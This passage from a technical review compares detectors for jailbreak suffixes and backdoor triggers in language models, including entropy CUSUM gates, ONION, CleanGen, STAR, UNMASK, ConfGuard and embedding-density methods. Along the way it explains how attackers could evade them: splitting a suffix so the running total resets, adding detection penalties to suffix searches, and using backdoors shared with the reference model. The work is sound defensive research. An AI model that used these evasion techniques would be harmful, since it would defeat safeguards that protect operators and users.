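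Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because, they argue, it allows a baseline drawn from the system prompt and NLL does not. Their reason is unclear, since the same pass over the system prompt also gives an NLL for every token. The difficulty may be that NLLs are very skewed. Most are small and a few are very large, so the median lies well below the mean and the total would tend to climb on ordinary text. A positive slack could correct for that. On these figures, the preference for a system-prompt baseline lowered F1 by 0.056, a large loss to accept for one number that the operator could get elsewhere.

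Accumulated NLL would also fit more naturally with the likelihood ratio. At its default settings, the algorithm in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* marks the same prompt suffixes as a CUSUM over NLL with a centre of 9.8, a scale of 1 and a threshold of 20. A lower centre would let the CUSUM respond to fluent suffixes too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite that algorithm but did not test against it. They acknowledge that their own CUSUM loses the classical guarantees on detection speed, which require independent observations and steps that are log-likelihood ratios.

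### A gate before a safety classifier

At the threshold that maximises F1, CPD Online raises too many false alarms to be the only basis for refusing requests. The breakdown of alarms on LLaMA-2-7B implies that it caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of legitimate prompts. In separate tests, its false positive rate was between 18% and 29%.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tried the detector as a first filter that scores every prompt and forwards only the suspicious ones to LLaMA Guard, Meta's language model for classifying content as safe or unsafe. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt. The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks (4.2%), and the legitimate prompts again had deliberately high perplexity.

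| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| CPD Online, then LLaMA Guard 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | none |
| CPD Online, then LLaMA Guard 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

The best windowed filters saved 18.2% and 13.5% of calls at about the same F1. The savings in the table are for the thresholds that saved the most calls among those whose rounded F1 tied for the best on this same stream. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, CPD Online saved 22.3% and 16.7%.

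Because the system flags a prompt only if both the gate and the classifier flag it, adding the gate cannot increase the number of attacks caught and may reduce it. The lower recall corresponds to roughly 20 more missed attacks with the first version of LLaMA Guard and 15 with the second. This loss is not apparent from F1 because false alarms fell or held steady.

AI companies use the same arrangement with different first stages. *Exstill* (2026) describes systems at Anthropic and OpenAI in which a low-compute classifier screens traffic and a stronger one checks what it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's first stage, a simple classifier trained on the protected model's internal activations, forwarded about 5.5% of production traffic, while CPD Online forwarded 58% and 66%. Ordinary traffic is easier to screen than a stream of unusual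 prompts, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the methods, but it suggests that a first stage trained on labelled examples can be far more selective.

Such training can cause a gate to miss new attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested lightweight gates in front of a stronger model that screens web requests. The stronger model alone caught 99% of path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a permitted folder and were absent from the training data. It caught only 19% behind a gate built on short character or word sequences. A rule set that had not been trained on any attacks raised this to 97%, but the combination caught only 29% of attempts to bypass authentication, most of which the rules scored as zero. A gate that responds only to raised entropy could similarly discard a fluent role-play jailbreak before it reaches a classifier that evaluates meaning.

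The amount of computation the gate adds depends on the serving software. Alshaalan and Rodrigues consider it negligible, but servers usually cache the work done on a repeated opening such as the system prompt. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, requesting the prompt's log-probabilities makes the server ignore that cache and process the full prompt again. With a 1,500-token system prompt and a 100-token message, the model would process 1,600 tokens instead of 100. An operator can avoid this by computing the entropies inside the server.

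### Messages unlike the system prompt

An English system prompt is a poor guide to how uncertain a model should be on Finnish text. If the bank's baseline is 2.0 with a scale of 1.0, and the model's entropy on Finnish averages 2.6, each token adds an average of 0.6 to the total. A threshold of 43.9 would let short Finnish questions through but flag most messages longer than about 74 tokens. Code or legal text could cause the same drift. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false alarms by language and domain, but they don't report such a breakdown. They excluded Finnish and Swahili from their separate tests with high-perplexity prompts because of how tokenizers split those languages.

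A request for a pancake recipe would probably pass the detector. Even if the system prompt describes the bank's business in detail, the detector reduces it to a typical level of uncertainty, which a recipe can easily match.

The detector also looks only for a rise in entropy. *DualSentinel* detects targeted attacks by a sustained *fall* in the entropy of the model's output. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) measured entropy at intermediate layers while models processed harmful requests. Compared with harmless prompts, entropy tended to fall over the course of the request in Llama and Qwen models and to rise in Gemma. The size and direction of the effect depended on which harmless prompts were used. For Llama, the AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.35 when the harmless prompts resembled harmful requests. The harmful requests were not suffix attacks, so the findings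 do not contradict CPD Online's results, but they give no reason to expect that other attacks will raise entropy. A second CUSUM could detect falls but would cause more false alarms.

All the attacks in the benchmark came at the end of the user's message. The total can rise anywhere, so the method might also catch a garbled string at the beginning. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave that to future work, along with instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Those instructions would be harder to detect, because a harmless table or web page can also shift the entropy abruptly.

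They did not test attackers who know about the detector either, although some of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes were optimised to evade LLaMA Guard. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such attackers on similar detectors, which monitor a model's internal signals, by adding a penalty for detection to the suffix search. One of these detectors, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of the attacks, and 78% of the attacks on Llama 2 both evaded it and succeeded. An attacker could add a penalty for high entropy in the same way.

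An attacker could also let the total reset. With a baseline of 2.0 and a scale of 1.0, a completely predictable token has an entropy of zero and lowers the total by 2. A 40-token suffix that averages 1.5 above the baseline would raise the total to 60 and trigger the alarm. If the attacker put 15 predictable tokens between the suffix's two halves, the total would peak at 30 twice without triggering the alarm. The attack would succeed if the split suffix still worked as a jailbreak.

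## Choosing a reference for backdoor triggers

The detectors described so far flag prompts that are improbable as text, but a backdoor trigger can be ordinary text. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test whether an auditor could find the triggers. In some, "the year is 2027" switches on the planted behaviour and "the year is 2026" does not, though hardly any language model would assign the two phrases very different probabilities. Triggers in other models include the token "pls", a prompt in Gen-Z slang, and any mention of a particular famous person.

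Such a phrase is abnormal in its effect on the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* that earlier defences for language classifiers looked for anomalies in either the input or the output. They tested an input defence, ONION, which scores the words of the input, and an output defence, RAP. RAP adds a word that makes a classifier much less confident about clean text, and treats an input as suspicious if the confidence hardly changes, because a trigger keeps the output stable.

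A detector needs a model of what users write if it scores the input, and a model of what the system would have written without the trigger if it scores the output. An operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot observe this untriggered output directly and has to find a substitute for it.

### Deleting words one at a time

ONION is an early input-side defence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, compute the perplexity of a text under GPT-2, delete each word in turn, and measure how far the perplexity falls:

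f_i = p₀ − p_i

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and p_i is the perplexity without word i. The defence removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

Many attackers at the time used rare strings such as "mn" as triggers. In the film review "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", deleting "mn" lowers the perplexity by 149. But deleting the trigger "mb" from another poisoned review lowers it by only 86.88. Deleting "soccer" from a clean review that mentions a film's "soccer action" lowers it by 86.90, so any threshold that removes "mb" would also remove "soccer".

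Across several attacks and three datasets, ONION cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result) by an average of 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. In film reviews with rare-word triggers, it removed the trigger from 76% of the poisoned reviews, but it also deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean ones. These deletions rarely changed a sentiment classifier's output, but an operator who flagged every review with a deletion would have a false positive rate of 29%.

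ONION works less well against longer triggers. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used classifier, fell only from 100% to 76% on the same reviews. Deleting one word leaves the rest of the sentence in place and may not make it more fluent. The trigger "Greetings from the blue lighthouse" would pose the same problem. Qi and colleagues expected ONION to work poorly against triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a substituted word.

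Long prompts dilute ONION's scores, just as they dilute whole-prompt perplexity. In a ten-token review with a mean NLL of 4.0, an inserted token with an NLL of 12 scores 58. In a 100-token message with the same mean, the same token scores only 4.5, so a threshold tuned on single sentences would miss it.

### Checking each output token against a second model

CleanGen applies a likelihood ratio to the output. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, score each token that the defended model proposes:

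s_t = P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t−1) / P_ref(x_t | x₁, …, x_t−1)

P comes from the defended model, and P_ref comes from a separately tuned reference model that receives the same prompt, including any trigger. The reference model is the normal model, and the defended model serves as its own comparison model because no other model predicts a backdoor's output better than the one that contains it.

When the ratio reaches 20, CleanGen discards the token and the reference model writes one in its place. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only to tokens that the reference considers at most 5% likely. Li and colleagues built the reference by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples, and tested it on five backdoors:

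| Planted behaviour | What sets it off | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative remarks about Joe Biden | A request about him | 35% | 2% |
| Code that prints "pwned!" | A request for Python code | 45% | 0% |
| Mentions of McDonald's | Ordinary questions | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answer, one turn | A banking question joined to one about robbery | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answer, two turns | A banking question, then one about robbery | 65% | 2% |

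An input filter could hardly have caught these attacks without blocking legitimate questions about banking or Python. Scores on a test of general helpfulness barely changed.

On benign prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, which is low for a repair method but would be high for an alarm. If 1% of the tokens in ordinary answers crossed the threshold independently, 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one such token. Counting replacements would not help either. In the Python attack, where the planted line was only a small part of the code, triggered answers had fewer replacements than benign ones.

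*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned CleanGen into an alarm by flagging a prompt when the replacements substantially changed the meaning of the answer. The false positive rate, averaged over five kinds of trigger in a Llama model, was 2% on general chat, 16% on one set of multiple-choice questions and 54% on another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect the false positives arose because the defended model and the reference differed too much in size and fine-tuning. The defended model had learned to answer in the form "The answer is B", and the reference may not have. A bank's assistant would have the same problem with product names and house style, which are more likely under a fine-tuned model than a general one.

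### When both models have the backdoor

Suppose that a clean model would give the attacker's next token a probability of 0.001 and that the backdoor raises it to 0.9. The ratio is then:

Backdoor in the defended model only: 0.9 / 0.001 = 900

Backdoor in both models: 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

CleanGen replaces the token if the ratio is 900 and keeps it if the ratio is 1. The ratio is 1 when the reference has the same backdoor, which then cancels out as the misspellings did in the spam example. Even a weak copy of the backdoor in the reference is enough for CleanGen to keep the token. If the monitored model gives the token a probability of 90%, the ratio falls below the threshold of 20 once the reference gives it more than 4.5%.

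Li and colleagues tested backdoored reference models, but only with backdoors planted by a different attack from the one used on the target model. In six such combinations, the attack success rate stayed between 0% and 5%. This is expected, since a reference model with a different trigger behaves like a clean model on inputs containing the target's trigger. Li and colleagues excluded the case in which the same attacker had compromised both models, which they list as a limitation of the method.

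The attackers in these experiments poisoned the fine-tuning data, so the base models were clean. If the backdoor were already in the base model, a reference tuned from the same base would start with it too, and the tuning might not remove it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on the same 2,000 examples they had used to build the reference, this eliminated the McDonald's attack, but the Biden attack still succeeded 26% of the time, and the two-turn attack's success rate rose from 65% to 76%. In the ONION experiments on film reviews, four of five attacks on BERT still succeeded more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

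Comparing probabilities token by token requires two models that split text in the same way. The obvious place to find such a pair is within one model family, where the models are more likely to share an ancestor and their training data are most likely to overlap. Hughes and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume access to a trusted clean model. Someone auditing a downloaded model usually has no access to its training data, and an attacker inside a company may have deleted the poisoned examples.

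### Hiding the prompt from the same model

Another option is to keep the same model and change its input. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) targets attacks that plant a rule in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to the system prompt to multiply the final answer by 2.1 whenever a question contains "cf". A second, clean model would help little as a reference, because it might follow the rule too.

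STAR takes the reasoning that the model has written and computes the probability of each token twice, with the prompt and without it:

s_t = log P(r_t | x, r₁, …, r_t−1) − log P(r_t | r₁, …, r_t−1)

where x is the prompt and r is the reasoning. A CUSUM adds up the scores with a slack of 2 per token and raises an alarm above 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens, because the model has too little context to predict them without the prompt.

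Suppose an honest step has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.5 without it. Its score is 0.6, less than the slack, so the total stays at zero. If the model then writes "× 2.1" as two tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, each token scores 6.8 and adds 4.8 to the total, which reaches 9.6 and sets off the alarm.

These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two models of eight billion parameters:

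| Model | Attack | STAR, AUROC | ONION, AUROC | STAR, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Symbol as trigger | 1.0000 | 0.5675 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 | Phrase as trigger | 1.0000 | 0.5585 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 | Rule in system prompt | 1.0000 | 0.8773 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 | Symbol as trigger | 0.9996 | 0.5021 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 | Phrase as trigger | 0.9998 | 0.4811 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 | Rule in system prompt | 0.9997 | 0.6913 | 0.61 |

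The comparison may not be quite fair to ONION. Qi and colleagues designed ONION for inputs, but Park and colleagues describe their version in one place as removing input tokens and in another as scoring output tokens. ONION also had the higher AUROC in two tests of a larger Qwen3 model on a letter-manipulation task (0.86 against 0.75, and 0.88 against 0.85).

The last row of the table can combine a high AUROC with a low F1 because F1 depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. Park and colleagues used a threshold of 8.5 for every model and attack. The recalls in this test change in steps of 1/45, which suggests that it contained about 45 attacks. If STAR caught all of them and also raised 58 false alarms, F1 would be 90 / (90 + 58) = 0.61. Catching 20 of the 45 with no false alarms would give almost the same F1. Either way, 8.5 is the wrong threshold for this model and attack. A better one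 exists, because STAR caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%. An operator would have to find that threshold before relying on the detector.

No threshold can remove every false alarm, because the score measures how strongly the prompt affects the answer, whether or not that effect is malicious. A customer who asks for a list of fees with 21% tax added will get steps that look just as improbable without the prompt as the attacker's multiplication. Repeating an unusual surname from the prompt could have a similar effect. One token with a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.0001 without it adds 7.1 to the total, which is most of the amount needed to trigger an alarm.

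Park and colleagues tested only one kind of adaptive attack, in which the false step comes at the start of the reasoning, before the detector begins counting. Placing the step there usually ruined the attack. On commonsense questions, its success rate against the smaller Qwen3 model fell from 95% to 8%. They conclude that attackers must choose between evading STAR and succeeding.

The results on yes-or-no questions contradict this. With Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), the adapted attack still succeeded 60% of the time, and STAR's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. With Qwen3 (32 billion), the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and STAR caught 25% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. In these attacks, the reasoning begins with a statement that the conclusion will be reversed. That statement remains visible when the prompt is hidden, so the reversed answer is no longer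 surprising.

The STAR paper predicts that the method will also work on backdoors in a model's weights, but doesn't test this. A model that has memorised the attacker's text may need only the opening words of that text to predict the rest. The scores would then be high only for those first few tokens, and if the text came at the start of the answer, STAR would skip them.

### The suspect model can be a better reference than a clean one

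*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector that also compares a model with itself, but hides parts of the prompt. Masked diffusion models start from an answer made entirely of masked positions and fill it in over several steps. They can also predict a masked word in the prompt from the words on both sides, which ordinary left-to-right models do not do directly.

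The detector, UNMASK, computes two probabilities for each prompt token: c, when the model sees the rest of the prompt, and m, a context-free baseline in which the whole prompt is masked. It combines them into an independence score:

independence = m / (m + c)

In "my card is lost", the context makes "card" likely, so with c = 0.3 and m = 0.001, its score is 0.003. A trigger at the front of an unrelated request might have c = 0.00001 and m = 0.001, which gives a score of 0.99. UNMASK multiplies this score by a measure of how much the predicted answer changes when the token is masked. It flags the prompt if any token's product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

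Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted baselines. It needs both factors, because the effect on the answer alone was no better than guessing in one setting, and independence alone caught only 66% of triggers in another. UNMASK also detected "please", "given" and "function" as triggers at the start of coding requests, although "given" appears in 23% of clean ones. It is weaker on trigger phrases, since masking one word leaves the others in place. It caught 61% of prompts with one three-token trigger.

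Wang, Lin and colleagues then took c and m from a clean base model, still measuring the effect on the answer in the suspect model. For BadDLM, an attack that used "sudo" as its trigger, the source made almost no difference (AUROC 0.996 with the clean model and 0.994 with the suspect one). For SHADOWMASK, an attack with rare triggers such as "gallivanted", the clean model was much worse:

| Source of c and m | AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR |
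|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0.890 | 46% |
| Suspect model | 0.996 | 99% |

A likely reason is how SHADOWMASK plants the backdoor. During training it mixes the trigger in with the masks, so the poisoned model may learn to assign the trigger a higher probability wherever masks appear. That would raise m and push the independence score towards 1. A clean model has not learned this association and treats "gallivanted" as a rare word.

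CleanGen compares two models on the same prompt, so a backdoor that both models share cancels out. UNMASK and STAR instead use one model to score a token under two conditions. A backdoor in that model's weights is present both times, but it can still affect the two probabilities differently.

UNMASK can flag a harmless prompt if one word is out of place and important to the answer. In "Haiku please: how do I block my card?", nothing in the question predicts "haiku", and the word changes the whole answer. On unpoisoned models, the measured false positive rates were between 5.2% and 7.6%, against a target of 5%.

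In an adaptive test, the attacker trained the backdoor to have little effect on the model's initial predictions, which UNMASK measures. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one type of backdoor.

### Watching for answers that are too certain

ConfGuard monitors the probability of the most likely token at each step of the answer, without using a second distribution, and raises an alarm when more than ten in a row exceed 0.99. Eleven such tokens have a total NLL of at most about 0.11, so the detector flags text that is too probable, like the repeated sentences discussed earlier.

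Wang, Zhang and colleagues base the method on how often the attacker's text appears in training. If 10% of 10,000 examples end in the same malicious command and training makes three passes over the data, that command appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. The model memorizes the command and later generates it with high confidence throughout, whereas ordinary answers contain points where several continuations are plausible.

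With a Llama model and a command that downloads and runs a malicious script, ConfGuard caught between 97% and 99% of triggered prompts, depending on the dataset. The false positive rate was between 2% and 8%. It worked for triggers that ONION mostly missed, such as a sentence structure or the style of the Bible, since it does not examine the prompt. It added almost nothing to the response time, while CleanGen made responses take 2.4 times as long in the same comparison. (Li and colleagues had measured an average slowdown of 1.3 times per token.)

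On one set of multiple-choice questions, the false positive rate with a Qwen model rose to 19% on average and to 60% for one combination of trigger and target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen similar questions in training, which made it confident about its answers. A bank could cause the same problem by fine-tuning its assistant on thousands of replies that end with the same legal notice.

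The method also depends on the attacker wanting a fixed text. If a backdoor makes a model produce negative remarks about a politician, the wording can vary each time, leaving no long run of near-certain tokens. In tests on diffusion models, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that an adapted ConfGuard caught at most 7% of BadDLM's triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. Those models can produce long runs of high-confidence tokens even on clean prompts.

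### Which reference an operator can use

The options differ mainly in what the operator must have or know:

| Detector | Clean model needed | Tokenizer | Assumption about training | Benign inputs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | A general model such as GPT-2 | Any | None | Rare names, jargon, typing errors |
| CleanGen | A second model without the same backdoor | Must match | The two models share no poisoned source | Questions whose answers use house style or product names |
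| STAR | None | The model's own | Tested only with unaltered weights | Requests to convert figures or repeat unusual names |
| UNMASK | None | The model's own (masked diffusion only) | None, beyond some clean prompts for the threshold | Prompts in which one unexpected word changes the answer |
| ConfGuard | None | The model's own | The attacker's text was fixed and frequent | Questions with a standard answer |

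An operator who fine-tuned an assistant from a trusted base model is in the best position to use CleanGen. The base model has the right tokenizer and cannot contain a backdoor that entered through the fine-tuning data. However, using it as the reference does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the base model. To protect against that, the operator needs a separately trained reference model, and there may not be one with the same tokenizer.

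ONION would probably leave in the phrase "greetings from the blue lighthouse", which triggers the assistant to reply in rhyme, because the phrase is fluent. ConfGuard would miss the poems if each one were different. STAR might detect the first line, but the lines already written would then make further rhymes likely even without the prompt. CleanGen would have the best chance, since a clean model asked about a lost card assigns little probability to verse. But that model would also condition on the lines already written, and might assign more probability to further verse.

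If the attacker wanted the model to write a fixed malicious link, adding ConfGuard to CleanGen would help. A backdoor that both models share cancels in the ratio, but the defended model would still write the link with near certainty, which ConfGuard could detect. The bank's legal notice might set off both detectors, but the operator could prevent this by exempting word-for-word matches to approved texts.

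## Using a collection of safe prompts as the reference

Perplexity filters pass fluent jailbreaks because the wording is ordinary. Other detectors measure where a prompt falls relative to a collection of safe prompts, rather than how probable its words are. An encoder, a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, turns each prompt into a vector of about a thousand numbers, called an embedding. The detector fits a probability density to the embeddings of the safe prompts and flags new prompts that land where that density is low. This density defines what counts as normal, so what the detector flags depends on which prompts the operator puts in the collection.

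### Distance as a kind of likelihood

The simplest choice is a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The NLL of an embedding z is then

−log p(z) = ½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + constant

The product (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the centre in standard deviations, adjusting for how much each coordinate varies across safe prompts and how the coordinates correlate. A nearest-neighbour score assumes no particular shape for the distribution of safe prompts. It is the distance from z to its k-th nearest safe prompt, which is large where safe prompts are sparse.

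In the bank example, the role-play jailbreak would probably be near stories and film scripts and far from questions about cards, even if it reads smoothly. But a request for a pancake recipe would also be far from questions about cards.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested anomaly detection with the language model RoBERTa, without training it further. With newsgroup posts as the normal texts, the nearest-neighbour score separated them almost perfectly from seven other collections. When the normal and anomalous texts came from different categories of a single news dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance. At thresholds that passed 95% of the normal texts, the nearest-neighbour score missed 85% of the anomalies and Mahalanobis distance missed 94%.

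Researchers found that a pretrained model puts each source of text in its own cluster, which explains why a harmless new topic can stand out as much as an attack.

### Four comparisons with a safe corpus

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that learns only from safe prompts. Its main corpus contains about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three encoders each turn a prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length 1.

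T3 then draws a ball around every point, just large enough to reach the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Balls are small in crowded regions and large in empty ones. For each encoder, T3 computes four features of a test prompt, where m is the number of safe prompts:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in the ball of at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 |
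| Density | The number of safe prompts' balls that contain it, divided by k × m |
| Recall | The share of safe prompts that lie in the test prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if that ball contains at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 |

Suppose k is 5 and m is 20,000. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a new safe prompt has an expected density of 1/m, so it falls into five safe balls on average. If a jailbreak lies 0.9 from the nearest safe prompt and no safe ball has a radius above 0.6, the jailbreak falls into none of them, so its precision and density are both zero.

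Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 splits the corpus in half to avoid comparing prompts with themselves, then fits a second-stage model to the 12 numbers for safe prompts. One version uses a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves), and its anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the 12 numbers, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe data.

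Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test set, because those prompts determine the size of the test prompt's ball. If the jailbreak arrives with hundreds of similar ones, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.5 away, and its ball would contain no safe prompts. If it arrives alone in an hour of ordinary bank traffic, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be a customer's question 1.0 away, and its ball would contain safe prompts, as an innocent prompt's would. A wave of harmless messages about a new savings account could also look like a cluster of attacks.

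This matters because most of T3's accuracy comes from those two features. On four test sets, Ganguly and colleagues report error rates of 21% to 35% with precision and density alone, and 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features. Their analysis assumes all test prompts come from one distribution, whereas attacks on a live system are usually a small minority.

The expected recall of a safe prompt also depends on batch size. It is k/n for a test set of n prompts, so with k = 5 it is 0.0005 for 10,000 prompts but 0.16 for 32. A density fitted with one batch size would therefore not suit another. The researchers used batches of 32 when they ran T3 inside vLLM to check responses as the model wrote them. The checks added only 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

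### What the benchmarks measure

The paper defines FPR95 in the usual way, as a rate of false alarms, but its numbers look like rates of missed attacks. One test used 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts and gave a rate of 4.35%, which is exactly two out of 46 but is not a whole number out of 250. Another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, gave 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. The figures are therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that T3 *misses* at a false positive rate of 5%. Read that way, a selection of the results is:

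| Test set | T3 with mixture | T3 with SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 3% | 2% | 52% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| AdvBench | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 54% | 45% | 67% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59% | 68% | 71% |
| HarmBench | 67% | 59% | 36% |
| BeaverTails | 78% | 88% | 73% |
| XSTest | 81% | 88% | 74% |

T3 did best on four of these eight sets. The paper's headline 37-fold improvement on OffensEval is over a classifier called DuoGuard. The improvement over Google's Perspective API, which did better than DuoGuard, is 26-fold. This large improvement may have little to do with offensiveness. The harmful examples are social media posts and the safe ones are instructions to an assistant, and Uppaal and colleagues' results show that embeddings easily separate texts from different sources. Scoring inoffensive posts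 from the same dataset would show how much of the improvement comes from the difference in source.

The transfer tests have the same weakness, because the safe prompts in each comparison came from the general collection. With no further training, T3's AUROC was above 0.99 for harmful prompts about programming, education and human resources, and at least 0.96 for cybersecurity and social media. Across 14 languages in one test, the AUROC of the SVM version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. But a detector that flagged every question about programming would also score well on harmful programming questions. The tests do not measure how often T3 would flag harmless questions about programming or harmless questions in Polish.

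The choice of encoder also affects the result, and an operator cannot assume that a better encoder will improve detection. Le Lan and Dinh's objection that a density depends on how the data are described applies fully to embeddings, because they are continuous. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the OffensEval test with larger embedding models, the miss rate rose from 2–3% to 28–41%. Part of the rise may come from using fewer encoders, if one large encoder replaced all three small ones.

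### When a density can work in thousands of dimensions

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) argues that a language model's internal activations have enough structure to make learning their density feasible, even over thousands of dimensions. Without such structure, this should be very hard, because even a large sample leaves most of the space empty.

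The method records the model's activations at the last token of its response, so it monitors outputs. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, converts the roughly 4,000 activation values into 16,384 features, of which around 100 are active for a given input. Similar inputs tend to activate the same features, which the paper calls local sparsity. In three of the models, a median of about 20 dimensions captured 90% of the variation within a cluster of similar safe inputs.

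The simpler of the two detectors, FREQMASK-KM, sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. It keeps only the features that are active most often across the whole safe set, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. It scores a new input by summing the absolute differences between the input's retained features and those of the nearest cluster's centre. The second detector, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, learns which features to keep in each cluster and scores an input by how badly those features reconstruct the input's activations.

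Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how often FREQMASK-KM, fitted to n safe examples, disagrees with the version that unlimited safe data would produce. For K clusters of equal size, in each of which at most s retained features vary, the sampling error shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n). The total number of features, d, enters mainly through the number of examples needed to identify the most frequent ones:

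n ≥ (8 / γ²) × log(4d / δ)

Here γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 16,384 features, with γ and δ both equal to 0.05, this requires about 45,000 examples. Doubling the number of features adds only about 2,200 examples.

The theorem concerns how well the detector learns the safe data. As the paper acknowledges, it cannot show that unsafe inputs lie elsewhere. The bound also includes clustering errors of unknown size. It assumes that the autoencoder was trained on separate data, but in the experiments the autoencoder was trained on the same pool of safe data as the detector.

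The experiments used about 206,000 safe examples per model and three kinds of unsafe input: harmful requests, hateful text and adversarial attacks. The table gives the average share of unsafe inputs caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The mixture is an ordinary density fitted to the raw activations, and the probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

| Model | FREQMASK-KM | LEARNEDMASK-LORA | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
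|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 69% | 66% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 45% | 38% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 54% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 64% | 62% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 29% | 36% | 34% | 88% |

One-class detection is clearly feasible, but the evidence that local sparsity explains it is weaker. On the five larger models, the two sparse detectors had mean AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for the ordinary mixture. Chen and colleagues reply that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, at least implicitly, but that claim is hard to test. When they gave FREQMASK-KM a separate set of frequent features for each cluster, which should fit the theory better, its mean AUROC fell to 0.790.

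The researchers also chose settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral, FREQMASK-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with 25 or 100. An operator with only safe data could not have known to choose 50.

They also ran a suffix attack against two guarded models. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama 3 and 47 of 50 with Qwen2, and FREQMASK-KM flagged none of them. Chen and colleagues respond that they claim only to detect new attacks that do not adapt to the detector. But this attack optimised against the model's refusals and did not use the anomaly score, so it is close to the kind of attack the detector is supposed to catch.

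*TrajGuard* (2026) also compares a model's internal states with a benign reference, using Mahalanobis distance, but it tracks those states throughout the response instead of reading only the last token.

### Testing a batch instead of a prompt

A monitor can also use a two-sample test, which checks whether a whole batch of traffic and the safe collection could come from the same distribution. This test can detect a difference too small to show in any single prompt.

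Suppose safe prompts have anomaly scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacks have a mean of 1 with the same standard deviation. A detector that judges each prompt on its own at a false positive rate of 1% catches only 9% of the attacks. In a batch of 1,000 prompts that includes 100 attacks, the attacks raise the mean score by 0.1, about three times its standard error. A test of the mean that raises a false alarm on 1% of clean batches would detect this increase about 79% of the time.

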